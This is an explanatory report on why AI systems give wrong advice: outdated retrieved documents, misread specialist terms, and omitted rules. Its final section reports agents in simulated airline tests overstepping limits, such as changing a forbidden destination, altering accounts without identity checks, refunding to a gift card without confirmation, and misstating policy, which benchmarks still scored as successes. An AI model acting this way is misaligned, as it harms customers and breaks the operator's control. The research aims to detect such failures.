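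There is no figure for GPT-5.5 under a neutral prompt, so it is unknown how often an outdated document would mislead a model of that strength under ordinary prompting. The error rate also varies by subject. After an outdated document, GPT-5.5 got 12 of 46 legal questions and 2 of 18 software questions wrong. These rates are far lower than in medicine, but they come from small samples. A language model graded the written answers in these experiments, and its labels matched those of human reviewers for 185 of 200 answers.

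Models follow current documents just as readily. When Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models the up-to-date medical document with the same instruction, the models corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier mistakes and kept all their correct answers. Whether retrieval helps therefore depends on how often it finds the current version.

A rough calculation shows how demanding that condition is. Suppose that a model answers a share *A* of questions correctly unaided, that a current document always produces the right answer, and that an outdated one overturns a share *P* of correct answers and corrects none of the wrong ones. If a share *s* of retrieved documents are outdated, accuracy with retrieval is

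(1 − *s*) + *s* × *A* × (1 − *P*).

Retrieval beats the unaided model only if this exceeds *A*. For a weak model with *A* = 0.60 and *P* = 0.89, retrieval helps as long as fewer than about 43% of the documents are outdated. For a strong model with *A* = 0.95 and the same *P*, the limit is under 6%, or about one document in 18. A bad document lowers accuracy more when the model's own knowledge is better. These limits apply only to questions whose answers have changed, since an old document may still be correct on other questions.

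### Why a publication date is not enough

The year on a document does not show whether its advice still holds, since a 1995 guideline may still be in force and one from last spring may already have been replaced. Ahmed and colleagues tested how models handle this, using 50 reversed recommendations for which official sources state when the old recommendation stopped applying. They showed a model the same historical evidence, question and answer options twice, and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. The old recommendation was still valid on the earlier date but not on the later one.

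Each model's score was the share of old answers it gave on the earlier dates minus the share it gave on the later ones. A model that always switched at the right time would score 1, and a model that ignored the date would score 0. Two further versions of the prompt also included the date when the old evidence stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
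|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Even the larger models hardly changed their answers when the prompt included only dates. When it also included the point at which the evidence stopped applying, as either a sentence or a table, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases in each format. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases with the sentence and all 50 with the table.

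The poor scores in the first column are partly excusable, because someone who reads a 2012 recommendation in 2024 and doesn't know of a later one can't tell from the dates that it has lapsed. The explicit versions remove that uncertainty, so the model only has to compare two dates. They show that the larger models can act on a clear statement of validity, which is useful because software can supply one.

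Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether the date was producing the answer in the two larger models. They ran the pair of prompts and copied the model's internal state at the position of the question's date from one run to the other. This carried over most of the preference for the old or the new answer. Copying the state at the position of the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect. They chose up to 20 items per model on which the model already behaved correctly, so the experiment shows how the date affects an answer when it does, but gives little evidence of how often that happens.

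A general suspicion that a document is old is much less useful. In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues asked the two small models to label each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B labelled 76 of the outdated ones as uncertain. These doubts did not prevent wrong answers. When told to follow the document, Llama still answered incorrectly on 35 of 53 questions for which it had labelled the evidence superseded. The labels and answers came from separate prompts, so the model's label was not in its prompt when it answered. Model judges may have a similar problem if they check an answer against the same outdated document.

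### Applying only part of a new rule

Even if a system always retrieved the right document, the model would still have to work out how the change affects its advice. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this step alone in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes to individual recommendations, drawn from successive versions of clinical guidelines. They gave each of 14 models the earlier recommendation, evidence from the updated guideline and the years of both, and asked it to write the current recommendation.

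A grading model then judged each answer on several separate criteria. An answer recognised the revision if it reflected the direction or meaning of the change. It was clinically correct if it was consistent with the current recommendation. It fully incorporated the revision only if it included every clinically important component, such as who is eligible, the dose, the threshold and how strongly the guideline recommends the treatment.

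Spanish guidance on rectal cancer, an example from Guan and colleagues' collection of guidelines, which ChronoEvo draws on, changed between 2021 and 2025. For some patients, treatment before surgery works so well that doctors can no longer find the tumour. These patients can still have the operation, or they can "watch and wait", which means close monitoring without surgery. The 2021 guideline did not formally recommend watching and waiting, and reserved it for clinical trials and individually selected patients after review by a team of specialists. Under the 2025 version, doctors should present it as an option to patients with a well-documented complete response, because their outcomes are comparable to those after surgery.

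Suppose a model writes, "Watch and wait is now an accepted option after initial treatment for rectal cancer." This reflects the more favourable guidance but omits the requirement for a well-documented complete response. A patient whose tumour had only shrunk might take it as a reason to avoid an operation. Dropping a qualifier is also a form of overgeneralisation. If the model instead writes, "Doctors may now offer watch and wait to individually selected patients after a specialist team's review," it presents the old selection rule as the new advice, even though the sentence sounds more careful.

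The best-performing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions and fully incorporated 77.9%. Among the open models, which anyone can download, recognition ranged from 87.4% to 94.1% and full incorporation from 50.7% to 67.5%. Larger models did better in most families, but the gap between recognition and full incorporation shrank little with size. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had a full incorporation rate 4.7 percentage points higher than the 4-billion version, and its gap was 1.5 points narrower, a difference that could be due to chance.

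Incomplete answers are often still acceptable. 91.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically correct, so at least six in ten of its incomplete answers were consistent with current guidance. Zeng and colleagues also had two physicians assess 300 answers, a sample that deliberately overrepresented certain kinds of revision. The physicians judged that 144 did not fully incorporate the change and that 61 of those were clinically incorrect.

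An answer can be incomplete without being outdated. Qwen3-4B, the model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, did not fully incorporate 41.5% of revisions, but it kept superseded guidance in only 5.9% of its answers. Many of the other failures were omissions or mistakes about the new rule, such as the wrong population or the wrong strength of recommendation. ChronoEvo is therefore better evidence that models apply revisions incompletely than that they repeat old advice.

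Qwen3-4B kept outdated advice more often when a guideline had adjusted an existing recommendation than when it had added a new one. It did so in 10.7% of cases where the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, 10.6% where more people had become eligible, and 3.0% where the recommendation was new. This makes sense because a new recommendation has no earlier version to carry over. In an adjusted one, most of the old sentence is still right, and the change may be a single word, such as "may" becoming "should".

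Zeng and colleagues then told Qwen3-4B to give updated evidence priority over older guidance. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share that mixed incompatible parts of the old and new advice fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. The share that fully incorporated the new guidance went from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that chance could explain. They tested the instruction only on this small model, so a stronger one might respond differently.

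The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-5 extracted the revisions, verified them and graded the answers, so its misreadings could affect all three stages. The physicians' results suggest that its grading was only slightly generous. They found full incorporation in 52.0% of the answers they assessed, compared with 57.3% by GPT-5's count.

### Overruled law

The same problem occurs in law, where a court opinion stays in the law reports, unchanged, after a later court has overruled it. A lawyer could quote the authentic opinion word for word and still misstate current law.

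*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) uses abortion law as an example. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that states could not place an "undue burden" on a woman seeking an abortion before the fetus was viable. The court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). A system asked whether the undue-burden test still governs constitutional challenges in 2026 might say yes and cite *Casey*. An evaluation would pass this answer if it checked only that the case exists, concerns the right subject, and supports the description of the test. A correct answer would say that the test no longer governs federal constitutional challenges, although state constitutions and statutes may offer separate protection.

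Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that evaluators should check whether the law justifies each important claim, which they call legal warrant. A source warrants a claim if it exists, supports the claim, applies in the relevant jurisdiction and circumstances, is current on the date of the analysis, and has the legal status the answer gives it. The *Casey* answer fails because its source is no longer current. Because the test includes the date, a sentence that is right in a history of abortion law can be wrong in advice to a client.

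They wrote the sample answers themselves, so the example shows how a citation check can miss an overruled case, but not how often models make the mistake. They say, though, that it mirrors failures in a 2025 audit of AI legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues.

The end of *Chevron* deference is harder to handle. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), federal courts accepted a government agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, until the Supreme Court overruled the decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024. Ahmed and colleagues cite this reversal, among others, to explain why models fall behind. Four decades of opinions, textbooks and articles treat the doctrine as settled, so a model's training data may contain far more text that applies it than text that mentions it was overruled.

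As with the rectal cancer guideline, a model that has learned of *Loper Bright* can still apply it wrongly. The court said it was not calling into question earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*, so rulings that upheld particular agency actions remain precedents. An answer that told a company to rely on *Chevron* in a new case would be outdated, but it would also be wrong to treat all those earlier rulings as void.

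### Outdated statements in news answers

Benchmarks for outdated facts consist of questions whose answers have changed, so they cannot show how often such errors appear in ordinary use. To measure that, researchers have to sample real or realistic questions and sort the errors by kind. News is a good subject for this because the facts change quickly and journalists can check them.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, conducted the largest such audit. In June and July 2025, staff from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers to news questions, according to the EBU and BBC guide to the errors they found. EBU (2025) reported that 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, "including hallucinated details and outdated information". Because that figure also counts invented details, at most 20% of answers had a major outdated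 fact, and the true share could be much lower.

The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current Pope months after his death, and that Gemini misstated changes to a law on disposable vapes. The first error looks like a fact learned before the Pope died, but a reader could not tell whether the model had relied on its training or on an old article it had retrieved. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because more retrieval might reduce errors that come from training but increase those that come from old articles.

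EBU and BBC researchers reported that the share of the assistants' answers to the BBC's own questions that had a significant problem of any type fell from 51% in an earlier study to 37%. Both figures are for systems from 2025 or before, and neither separates outdated facts from other faults, so they cannot show whether this error has become rarer.

Answer keys can also go out of date, which makes auditing harder. Huang and colleagues tested their retrained model on MedGUIDE, an older benchmark whose lung cancer questions largely follow superseded guidance. Retraining had raised the model's accuracy from 44.8% to 58.4% on lung cancer cases graded by current standards, but its score on MedGUIDE's lung cancer questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. Someone who looked only at MedGUIDE would conclude that retraining had made the model worse.

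Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to the old answer key, which is plausible but probably incomplete. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the same outdated lung cancer questions and also did slightly better than the retrained model on the current benchmark as a whole. An up-to-date model can apparently still score well on the old test, so some of the small model's fall may have other causes.

### Giving software the right dates

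The most effective remedy in Ahmed and colleagues' experiments was to tell a large model when the old evidence stopped applying. To do this, a system needs more than each document's publication date. It helps to record when a rule took effect and when it lapsed, and to link to whatever replaced it. In law, commercial services called citators already track how later decisions treat earlier ones. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend that legal search tools index this history along with each source's jurisdiction and effective date, so that software can filter out an overruled case or warn the model about it.

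Another approach is to rank newer documents higher, so that the model is less likely to see an old one. Ahmed and colleagues tested a method that first selects the four documents closest in meaning to the question, then gives each a score:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement notice.

Similarity measures how close the document's meaning is to the question's. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest. The last term is 1 if the document contains explicit language about one rule replacing another, and 0 otherwise.

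In a collection that spans 25 years, a document from 2024 scores 0.04 points higher for recency than one from 2022. The older document will still rank first if its similarity to the question is more than 0.08 higher, which might happen if its wording matches the question closely. With a ten-year gap, the newer document's advantage grows to 0.2 points, and the older one needs a similarity lead of more than 0.4 to rank first. The method is therefore weakest just after a revision, when the superseded version is only slightly older than its replacement.

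When each question had one current and two outdated documents, all accurately dated, this ranking reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but most of it remained. GPT-4o's rate on legal questions, for example, fell from 70% to 61%. In an earlier, more idealised test, simply preferring the newest document eliminated poisoning, reducing GPT-4o's wrong answers from 16 out of 66 to none.

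A system that prefers new documents can also pick the wrong one. Taranukhin and Shwartz list suspended rules and rules not yet in effect among the sources a system might wrongly treat as current law. Either could be the newest document in the collection. The newest document might also be a commentary or a draft, while the rule in force is several years old. Selecting documents by validity date instead of recency deals with these cases.

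Both methods need correct dates, and software cannot always get them from the original source. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to automatically archive the official pages behind their 87 medical reversals, 48 of the pages blocked the attempt or were unavailable. Without dates, the ranking method made no statistically significant difference to the poisoning rate, which rose slightly in one of the four comparisons. With incorrect dates, it never selected the current document in any of the four subject areas and did worse than a search that ignored dates.

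## Specialist terms read in the wrong sense

Someone who misreads a specialist term has the right word, often copied correctly from a source, but gives it the wrong meaning. The hospital memo made this mistake with "statistically significant". Accurate dates would not have prevented it, because the term meant the same thing to statisticians a year earlier.

A misread specialist term differs from a vague one because specialists agree on what it means and would reject the sense used in the text. As an example of vagueness, *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a park that bans vehicles, where people may disagree about whether the ban covers an ambulance. A judge has to decide, and the law sometimes supplies a tie-breaker. For instance, courts read an ambiguous term in an insurance policy in favour of the person insured (Colorado Lawyer, 2026).

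A model's wrong answer can come from misreading a term or from lacking knowledge of the subject. One way to tell which is to replace the term with its definition and ask the question again. If the answer is now right, the model had enough knowledge and had misread the term. If the answer is still wrong, the error probably has another cause.

### Where the wrong sense comes from

Some terms are rare words coined by specialists, such as "megathrust", a huge fault where one of the Earth's plates slides beneath another. In *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology*, Minder, Wisniewski and Kübler (2026) asked four models for the French equivalents of 160 terms from earth science and language technology. For "megathrust earthquake", one answer was *séisme de mégaséquence* ("megasequence earthquake") instead of the correct *séisme de méga-chevauchement*. A megasequence is a thick series of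 rock layers, so the answer sounds geological but refers to the wrong thing.

Other terms are everyday words with a technical sense. An accountant calls a misstatement "material" if it could reasonably be expected to influence the people who rely on the accounts, so even a small one can be material. In English and American contract law, "consideration" means what each side gives or promises in exchange, rather than careful thought. On a European drug leaflet, a "rare" side effect is one that affects between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 people. *AI misrepresents medical risk terms* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a test of four commercial models on 800 patient-style prompts containing risk terms like this. The models often declined to give a number, and when they gave one, it often didn't match the regulators' definitions.

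A term can also have different meanings in different settings. "Cloud" means different things to a meteorologist and a software engineer. In the British Parliament, tabling a motion means putting it forward for debate, but in the US Congress it means setting it aside. A contract can give a word a meaning that applies only in that document.

Abbreviations can also be read in the wrong sense. In clinical notes, "MR" can mean "mister", "mitral regurgitation" (a leaking heart valve) or "modified release" (a drug that the body absorbs slowly), according to *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning*. Physicians misread abbreviations too, and 9% to 12% of those in Malaysia had made a wrong diagnosis or given a wrong treatment as a result. *Diagnosis decoded* examined German hospital discharge summaries and found at least one abbreviation in 92% of diagnosis sections.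 "CA" could stand for carcinoma, coronary artery, cancer antigen or circa.

### From a misread word to bad advice

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) includes an example from a real distribution agreement. The agreement defines "Trademarks" as only the names in its Exhibit A, and a separate clause requires the distributor to tell the manufacturer about unauthorised use of the Trademarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra was asked whether the distributor must report another company's similar name that is not in the exhibit. It answered wrongly when it was given only the clause, and correctly when it was also given the definition.

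The test was multiple choice, so the model's reasoning is unknown, but it is easy to reconstruct how an adviser would reach the wrong answer:

1. Trademarks are the names that identify a company's goods.
2. A rival's confusingly similar name exploits them without permission.
3. The clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use.
4. The distributor must therefore report the rival, and will breach the contract if it doesn't.

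The advice is wrong at the first step, but the rest follows consistently from it. It would be good advice if the agreement used the word in its ordinary sense. Checking it against the reporting clause would not reveal the error, because the advice quotes that clause accurately and the evidence against it is in an exhibit at the back.

An unnecessary report does little harm, but the same misreading would do more in a clause that let the distributor print the Trademarks on its packaging, because the distributor might then use brand names without permission.

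Lawyers capitalise defined terms, so a capital letter is a clue that a definition exists somewhere. A careful lawyer would look it up, but a model that answers from a few retrieved passages may not have it. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval experiments on contracts, only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets of passages contained the relevant definition.

### Familiar words cause more errors than invented ones

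To find out which terms cause the most trouble, Wu and Xiao invented a vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group. It included common words with new meanings, made-up words, and common words in their usual sense. They asked two models the same 456 multiple-choice questions about the terms without supplying the definitions.

| Type of term | Errors by GPT-6-astra | Errors by DeepSeek V4 Flash |
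|---|---|---|
| Common word, new meaning | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Invented word | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Common word, usual meaning | 4.2% | 14.8% |

The likely reason is that the models had already learned a meaning for a familiar word but had to infer an invented word's meaning from context. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because a passage may contain no hint that a word has a special sense. The models also had to choose an option, so the test does not measure how often they would have asked for a definition if they could.

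Asking again seldom helped. In a larger set of 761 questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash initially gave wrong answers to 168 of those about redefined words. When Wu and Xiao asked it each question ten more times, it repeated its wrong answer every time on 74 of them. Taking the majority answer still left 110 wrong. Comparing the model's stated confidence in a right and a wrong answer about redefined words identified the wrong one about half the time, no better than chance.

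Minder and colleagues also found that models' stated confidence remained high for many wrong French terms, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence fell more than the other models' when it was wrong. A confident tone is reasonable for the model, since the sentence makes sense with the meaning it has given the word, but the tone gives the reader no warning of the error.

### Judging definitions in software engineering

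The largest recent test of technical vocabulary is *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, July 2026). It used 4,618 definitions from an international standard that covers terms such as "fault", "failure" and "error", which software engineers use for three different things. A program made a false version of each definition, deleting a phrase from 2,678 of them and swapping key words for related ones in the other 1,940. Models then judged whether each definition, true or false, was correct.

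The last column of the table averages the two rates. A model that guessed at random or rejected everything would average 50%. "With reasoning" means the model works through a problem in writing before it answers.

| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6% | 63.0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66% |
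| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56% |

Most of the models caught nearly all the false definitions, but mainly because they rejected most definitions. Ejaz and colleagues had instead expected the models to have memorised the standard and to be too tolerant of loose wording. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only one to accept most of the correct definitions, and it also accepted more than a third of the false ones.

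The researchers read samples of the models' explanations and found that, in five of the six set-ups, 86% to 98% of the sampled wrong rejections rested on a misreading or an invented fault. The exception was GPT-5.2 with reasoning, whose criticisms were mostly coherent but held the definition to too strict a standard. The prompt may partly explain this, because it asked whether a "technical definition" was correct without naming the standard, and a terse dictionary entry can look incomplete to someone who doesn't know which dictionary it comes from.

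Some models worked out what a term covers but still accepted a false definition of it. The standard defines "standby redundancy" as the use of spare elements that stay inactive until a failure occurs in a primary element. The false version left out "in a primary element". GPT-5.2 correctly explained that the spare starts up when the primary element fails, but it filled in the missing words from its own knowledge and accepted the false version. In 62% of the sampled cases where Claude Opus 4.6 accepted a false definition, its explanation touched on the flaw and excused it. Ejaz and colleagues therefore warn researchers against using models to label data when the instructions leave terms undefined, because the models may misjudge what a term covers and may ignore the right reading even when they reach it.

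Every model did better on swapped words than on deleted phrases. Of the 69 false definitions that all of them accepted, 62 had a phrase missing. Swapped words may have been easier to catch because some of them produced English that is odd whatever the subject. One swapped version described an ontology, a formal map of the concepts in a field, as the "logical structure of the relation used to describe a domain of aspects". The shortened definition of standby redundancy, by contrast, still reads well.

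These figures measure how well models judge definitions, not how often they misuse terms in their own writing. A model that wrongly rejects a definition of "failure" may still use the word correctly in a report. In practice, an objection from one of these models is weak evidence that a definition is flawed.

### General and medical models on jargon

Training a model on a field's texts should help it with that field's vocabulary. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun tested this in September 2026 on two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. One was the general version, and the other was UltraMedical, which its developers had trained further on medical text.

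One task was to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options, given the patient note it appeared in. The terms included coined words such as "hydromyelia", a build-up of fluid inside the spinal cord. The general model scored 76.1% and the medical model 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The other task was to decide whether a word in a note was jargon, meaning a term that a layperson would probably not understand. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical model 53.1%. Random guessing would have scored 50%.

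Only the medical model was wrong on 368 items, and in 367 of them it had labelled an ordinary word as jargon. Its false alarms included "tablet" and "addiction". Only the general model was wrong on 197 items, and in 196 of them it had missed jargon, occasionally an everyday word with a special clinical meaning. Across the whole task, however, the general model missed jargon about as often as it raised false alarms. The medical model was also more overconfident on both tasks.

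Keng and Sun gave the general model a similar task in materials science, and it identified jargon with 73.9% accuracy. A few of its internal components helped with jargon in both fields but not with an unrelated reading test, which suggests that some of the model's knowledge of specialist language was not tied to one subject. Keng and Sun report no materials-science score for the medical model, so their results compare general and specialist training only in medicine.

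The result also rests on one small model family, first released in 2024, and on one way of training a medical version. A different training set might have produced a better medical version. The result shows that medical training doesn't guarantee a better grasp of medical words, but not that it usually makes that grasp worse.

### Rare words in Galen's Greek

Galen, a Greek physician of the second century, wrote both theory and recipes, which makes his work a useful test of how vocabulary affects a model. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (February 2026), Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each translate 20 passages of his work. Ten came from *On Mixtures*, a theoretical work with two modern English translations, and ten from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. Specialists marked all 60 translations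 without knowing which model had produced each one.

They counted each minor error as 1 point, each major error as 5 and each critical error as 25, and calculated

score = 100 − 100 × (penalty points / number of words).

A single critical error in 250 words therefore takes ten points off the score.

The 30 translations of *On Mixtures* averaged 95.2 and contained five critical errors, while those of the recipe book averaged 79.9 and contained 57. Three quarters of all the errors in the recipes concerned terminology. Many of the words the models got wrong, such as *elelisphakos*, the herb sage, have a clear English equivalent that an expert would know. Even scholars are unsure what some of the others mean, including the names of some copper compounds.

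The errors were concentrated in two passages full of names of minerals, plants and drugs. In those passages, more than 40% of the distinct words were rare or absent in a ten-million-word collection of mostly literary Greek. No other passage went above 24%. Without those two passages, the recipe book's average score rose to 91.4, close to the score for *On Mixtures*.

Across the ten recipe passages, the share of rare words had a correlation of −0.97 with the translation score, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Without the two extreme passages, the correlation fell to −0.71, based on only eight passages. Very dense technical vocabulary was clearly associated with failure, but the effect of a slightly higher share of rare words is much less certain. Models may have done well on *On Mixtures* partly because they had seen its published translations in training, though their good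 scores on the plainer recipe passages suggest that this was not the main reason.

The bad translations still read fluently. COMET, a widely used program for scoring translations, gave 73.3% to a ChatGPT passage that the specialists scored at zero. On average, the specialists rated the two worst passages 57 points below the rest of the recipe book, while COMET rated them about five points below. Someone who relied on COMET or could not read Greek would have had little reason to suspect those two passages more than the others.

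Rarity predicted errors in Galen, yet in Wu and Xiao's tests invented words caused fewer errors than familiar words with new meanings. These findings are compatible because a model can misread a word either when it has seen few examples of it in training or when most of those examples used a different sense. A program can flag rare words by counting how often they occur, as Zainaldin and colleagues propose, but this would miss common words such as "material" or "Trademarks".

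### Recent tests in law, accounting and medicine

Tests of legal terms of art usually test other skills too. Vals AI's *CaseLaw*, a set of private questions about Canadian court cases, covers at least seven things, including terms of art, finding relevant cases and doing calculations. Grok 4.3 ranked first in May 2026 with 79.3%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 73.4%, but these overall scores don't separately measure how well the models understand legal terms.

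Most other legal research concerns the ordinary meaning of words, which some US judges have tried to establish by consulting a chatbot. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' answers were at best moderately correlated with people's judgements on similar questions. Judges therefore have reason to be careful, but the finding is not evidence about how models read terms with a fixed technical sense.

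Accounting is harder still to assess. *Evaluating Accounting Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the reasoning of GPT-4 and Chinese GLM models on accounting principles, financial reporting, cost accounting and auditing. Its benchmark is not designed to test separately whether a model reads "material" in its accounting sense.

Medicine has more direct evidence. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about numbers in patient records and found that abbreviations and missing units could substantially reduce their accuracy. In *Medical Abbreviation Disambiguation with Large Language Models*, GPT-4 did much better than Llama models at expanding ambiguous abbreviations from research abstracts, but all of these models are now old. In the children's emergency department described earlier, doctors missed most of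 the abbreviations that a model had expanded wrongly.

Strong models usually understand common technical vocabulary in ordinary explanatory prose, as the translations of *On Mixtures* show, and they can nearly always apply a definition given in the prompt. Wu and Xiao gave models 1,244 questions in which the prompt redefined a word. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, compared with 63.0% for the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

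### Definitions, glossaries and marked guesses

The simplest remedy is to put the definition in the prompt. Ejaz and colleagues recommend this even for standard terms in a field, though they did not test it. Wu and Xiao tested it on their invented vocabulary. DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy rose from 69.9% to 96.6% with the original definition, and to 94.9% with a model-written paraphrase of it.

The definition has to come from the source. When DeepSeek wrote its own explanation of each term without seeing the definition, its accuracy was 70.8%, hardly better than with no explanation. Its explanations corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. If a model misreads a term, asking it to define the term before it answers may therefore only lead it to write down the wrong definition.

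Results for real contracts were more mixed. In a set of 1,500 questions chosen to include many hard ones, adding the contract's definition raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. It corrected 163 of 320 errors but also made 83 right answers wrong. On a separate set of 671 questions about the definitions themselves, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 98.2% with the contract's own wording and to 90.3% with a paraphrase. So adding a definition removes most errors when the answer depends on it, but helps much less when the answer also depends on another clause or exhibit.

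Some of the remaining errors may come from faults in the test. A model drafted the questions and the answer key. One of the researchers reviewed 27 questions and found that 14 were invalid or lacked support in the available source. The sample contained a disproportionate number of questions on which two checking models had disagreed, so the share of faulty questions in the whole set is probably lower. Even the answer about Trademarks is debatable, because in trademark law a confusingly similar name can infringe a listed one.

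A glossary for a whole organisation extends the same idea, if each entry records where its meaning applies. A hospital's entry for "MR" needs to give separate meanings for the cardiology ward and the pharmacy. *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* describes software that uses the department's name to interpret abbreviations when helping staff convert clinical notes into standard codes. It expands "PCI" to "percutaneous coronary intervention", a procedure to open a blocked heart artery, when the note comes from cardiology, and may expand it differently elsewhere. The workflow as a whole improved accuracy and roughly halved coding time, but those results do not isolate the effect of the department names.

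Demanding a source for each term failed as a safeguard when Minder and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked for a scientific reference and an example sentence for every French equivalent, and told the model not to invent any. Its scores fell in both fields. Most of the references did not exist, and the researchers could not find any of the example sentences anywhere. The model had no collection of documents to search, so a system with good retrieval might do better.

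When no definition is available, a writer can keep the original term and mark the translation as a guess. Translators of Greek technical prose already do this, and Zainaldin and colleagues suggest telling models to do the same, for example by writing "*chalkitis* [a copper mineral?]". They have not tested this. Their own prompt asked for the translation alone, with no explanations, so the translations could not include notes of doubt. Keeping the Greek word without a note would not be enough, because the specialists also marked down transliterations that were uninformative or misleading.

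Marking only the uncertain terms works only if the model is uncertain when it should be, which is doubtful for familiar words with special meanings. For abbreviations, a fixed rule avoids that problem. The SNOMED software writes the original beside every expansion, as in "percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI)". A doctor who sees "osteomyelitis (OM)" in a child's discharge summary can at least tell that the model chose the long form, and that "OM" may have meant otitis media, an ear infection.

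## Rules, permissions and approvals left out

Advice can lead someone to break a rule even when it is up to date and uses every technical term correctly. Following the hospital memo's instruction to email the discharge list could break a rule, because the memo left out the contract with the calling firm.

Omitting a constraint leaves out a limit on what to do, rather than something useful such as a treatment that a patient needs. People often overlook this kind of omission because whoever made the request usually gets what they asked for.

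### Four ways to leave out a constraint

A model may fail to apply a rule in its prompt. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested agents that handle customer requests for a simulated airline and have its written policy in their prompt. The policy forbids changes to a flight's origin or destination, but an agent running on Mistral-Large-3 changed a passenger's destination from LaGuardia to JFK.

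A model may also lack a rule that any professional in the field would know. A manager who asks for interview questions rarely explains employment law in the request. US employers generally may not ask applicants about disabilities before making a job offer, so a well-written list that includes "Do you have any medical conditions we should plan around?" could get the manager into trouble.

Sometimes a model leaves out a permission, which determines who may see or do something. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports seven instances in tests where OpenAI's o4-mini changed customers' accounts without verifying the customers' identity. The account holders may have wanted exactly those changes, but the agent had not established that it was dealing with them.

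In other cases the agent skips a step, such as an approval or a disclosure. One of Cao and colleagues' simulated customers changed a flight and asked for the refund on a travel certificate. The booking system rejected the certificate, so the agent, running on Kimi-K2-Thinking, put the $414 on the customer's gift card without asking. The policy required explicit confirmation before any financial action, so the same refund would have been allowed if the agent had asked and the customer had agreed.

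These cases can overlap, since o4-mini's instructions also required it to verify identities. It still helps to know whether the model had the rule, because supplying a missing rule may be enough to fix the problem, but repeating one the model already has may achieve little. Adding the rule to the prompt and trying again will often show which problem it is.

An answer can also leave out a permission that would have helped. Another Kimi agent told a customer that basic economy tickets cannot be modified, and didn't mention that the airline allows cabin upgrades. A customer who believed this might buy a new ticket unnecessarily.

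### Completed tasks that hide a violation

Cao and colleagues use the term "corrupt success" for a task that a benchmark records as completed even though the agent violated a requirement along the way. They studied τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an airline and an online shop. The agent has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records, and a second model, GPT-4.1, plays the customer. The benchmark scores the agent largely by comparing the final database with the correct one, so an agent that moves a customer's money without asking can get the same score as one that asks first.

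Cao and colleagues ran each task four times with each of three models, then had GPT-5 examine the transcripts. Its checks included policy compliance (whether the agent's actions followed the rules) and policy faithfulness (whether the agent's statements about the rules matched the written policy).

An agent can describe the rules correctly without following them, or follow them while describing them wrongly, so the two need separate checks. One Kimi agent described a 48-hour free cancellation window that does not exist in the airline's policy. If an agent says this but cancels nothing, it hasn't broken the rules. An agent could also break a rule it has described correctly, for example by saying that a ticket can't be changed and then changing it.

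Four more checks test whether the agent did what it claimed to have done, reported data such as prices accurately, respected the customer's stated wishes and answered the customer's questions. Each check gives a 1 or a 0. Cao and colleagues multiply all six results by the benchmark's own score, so a single failure turns a success into a zero.

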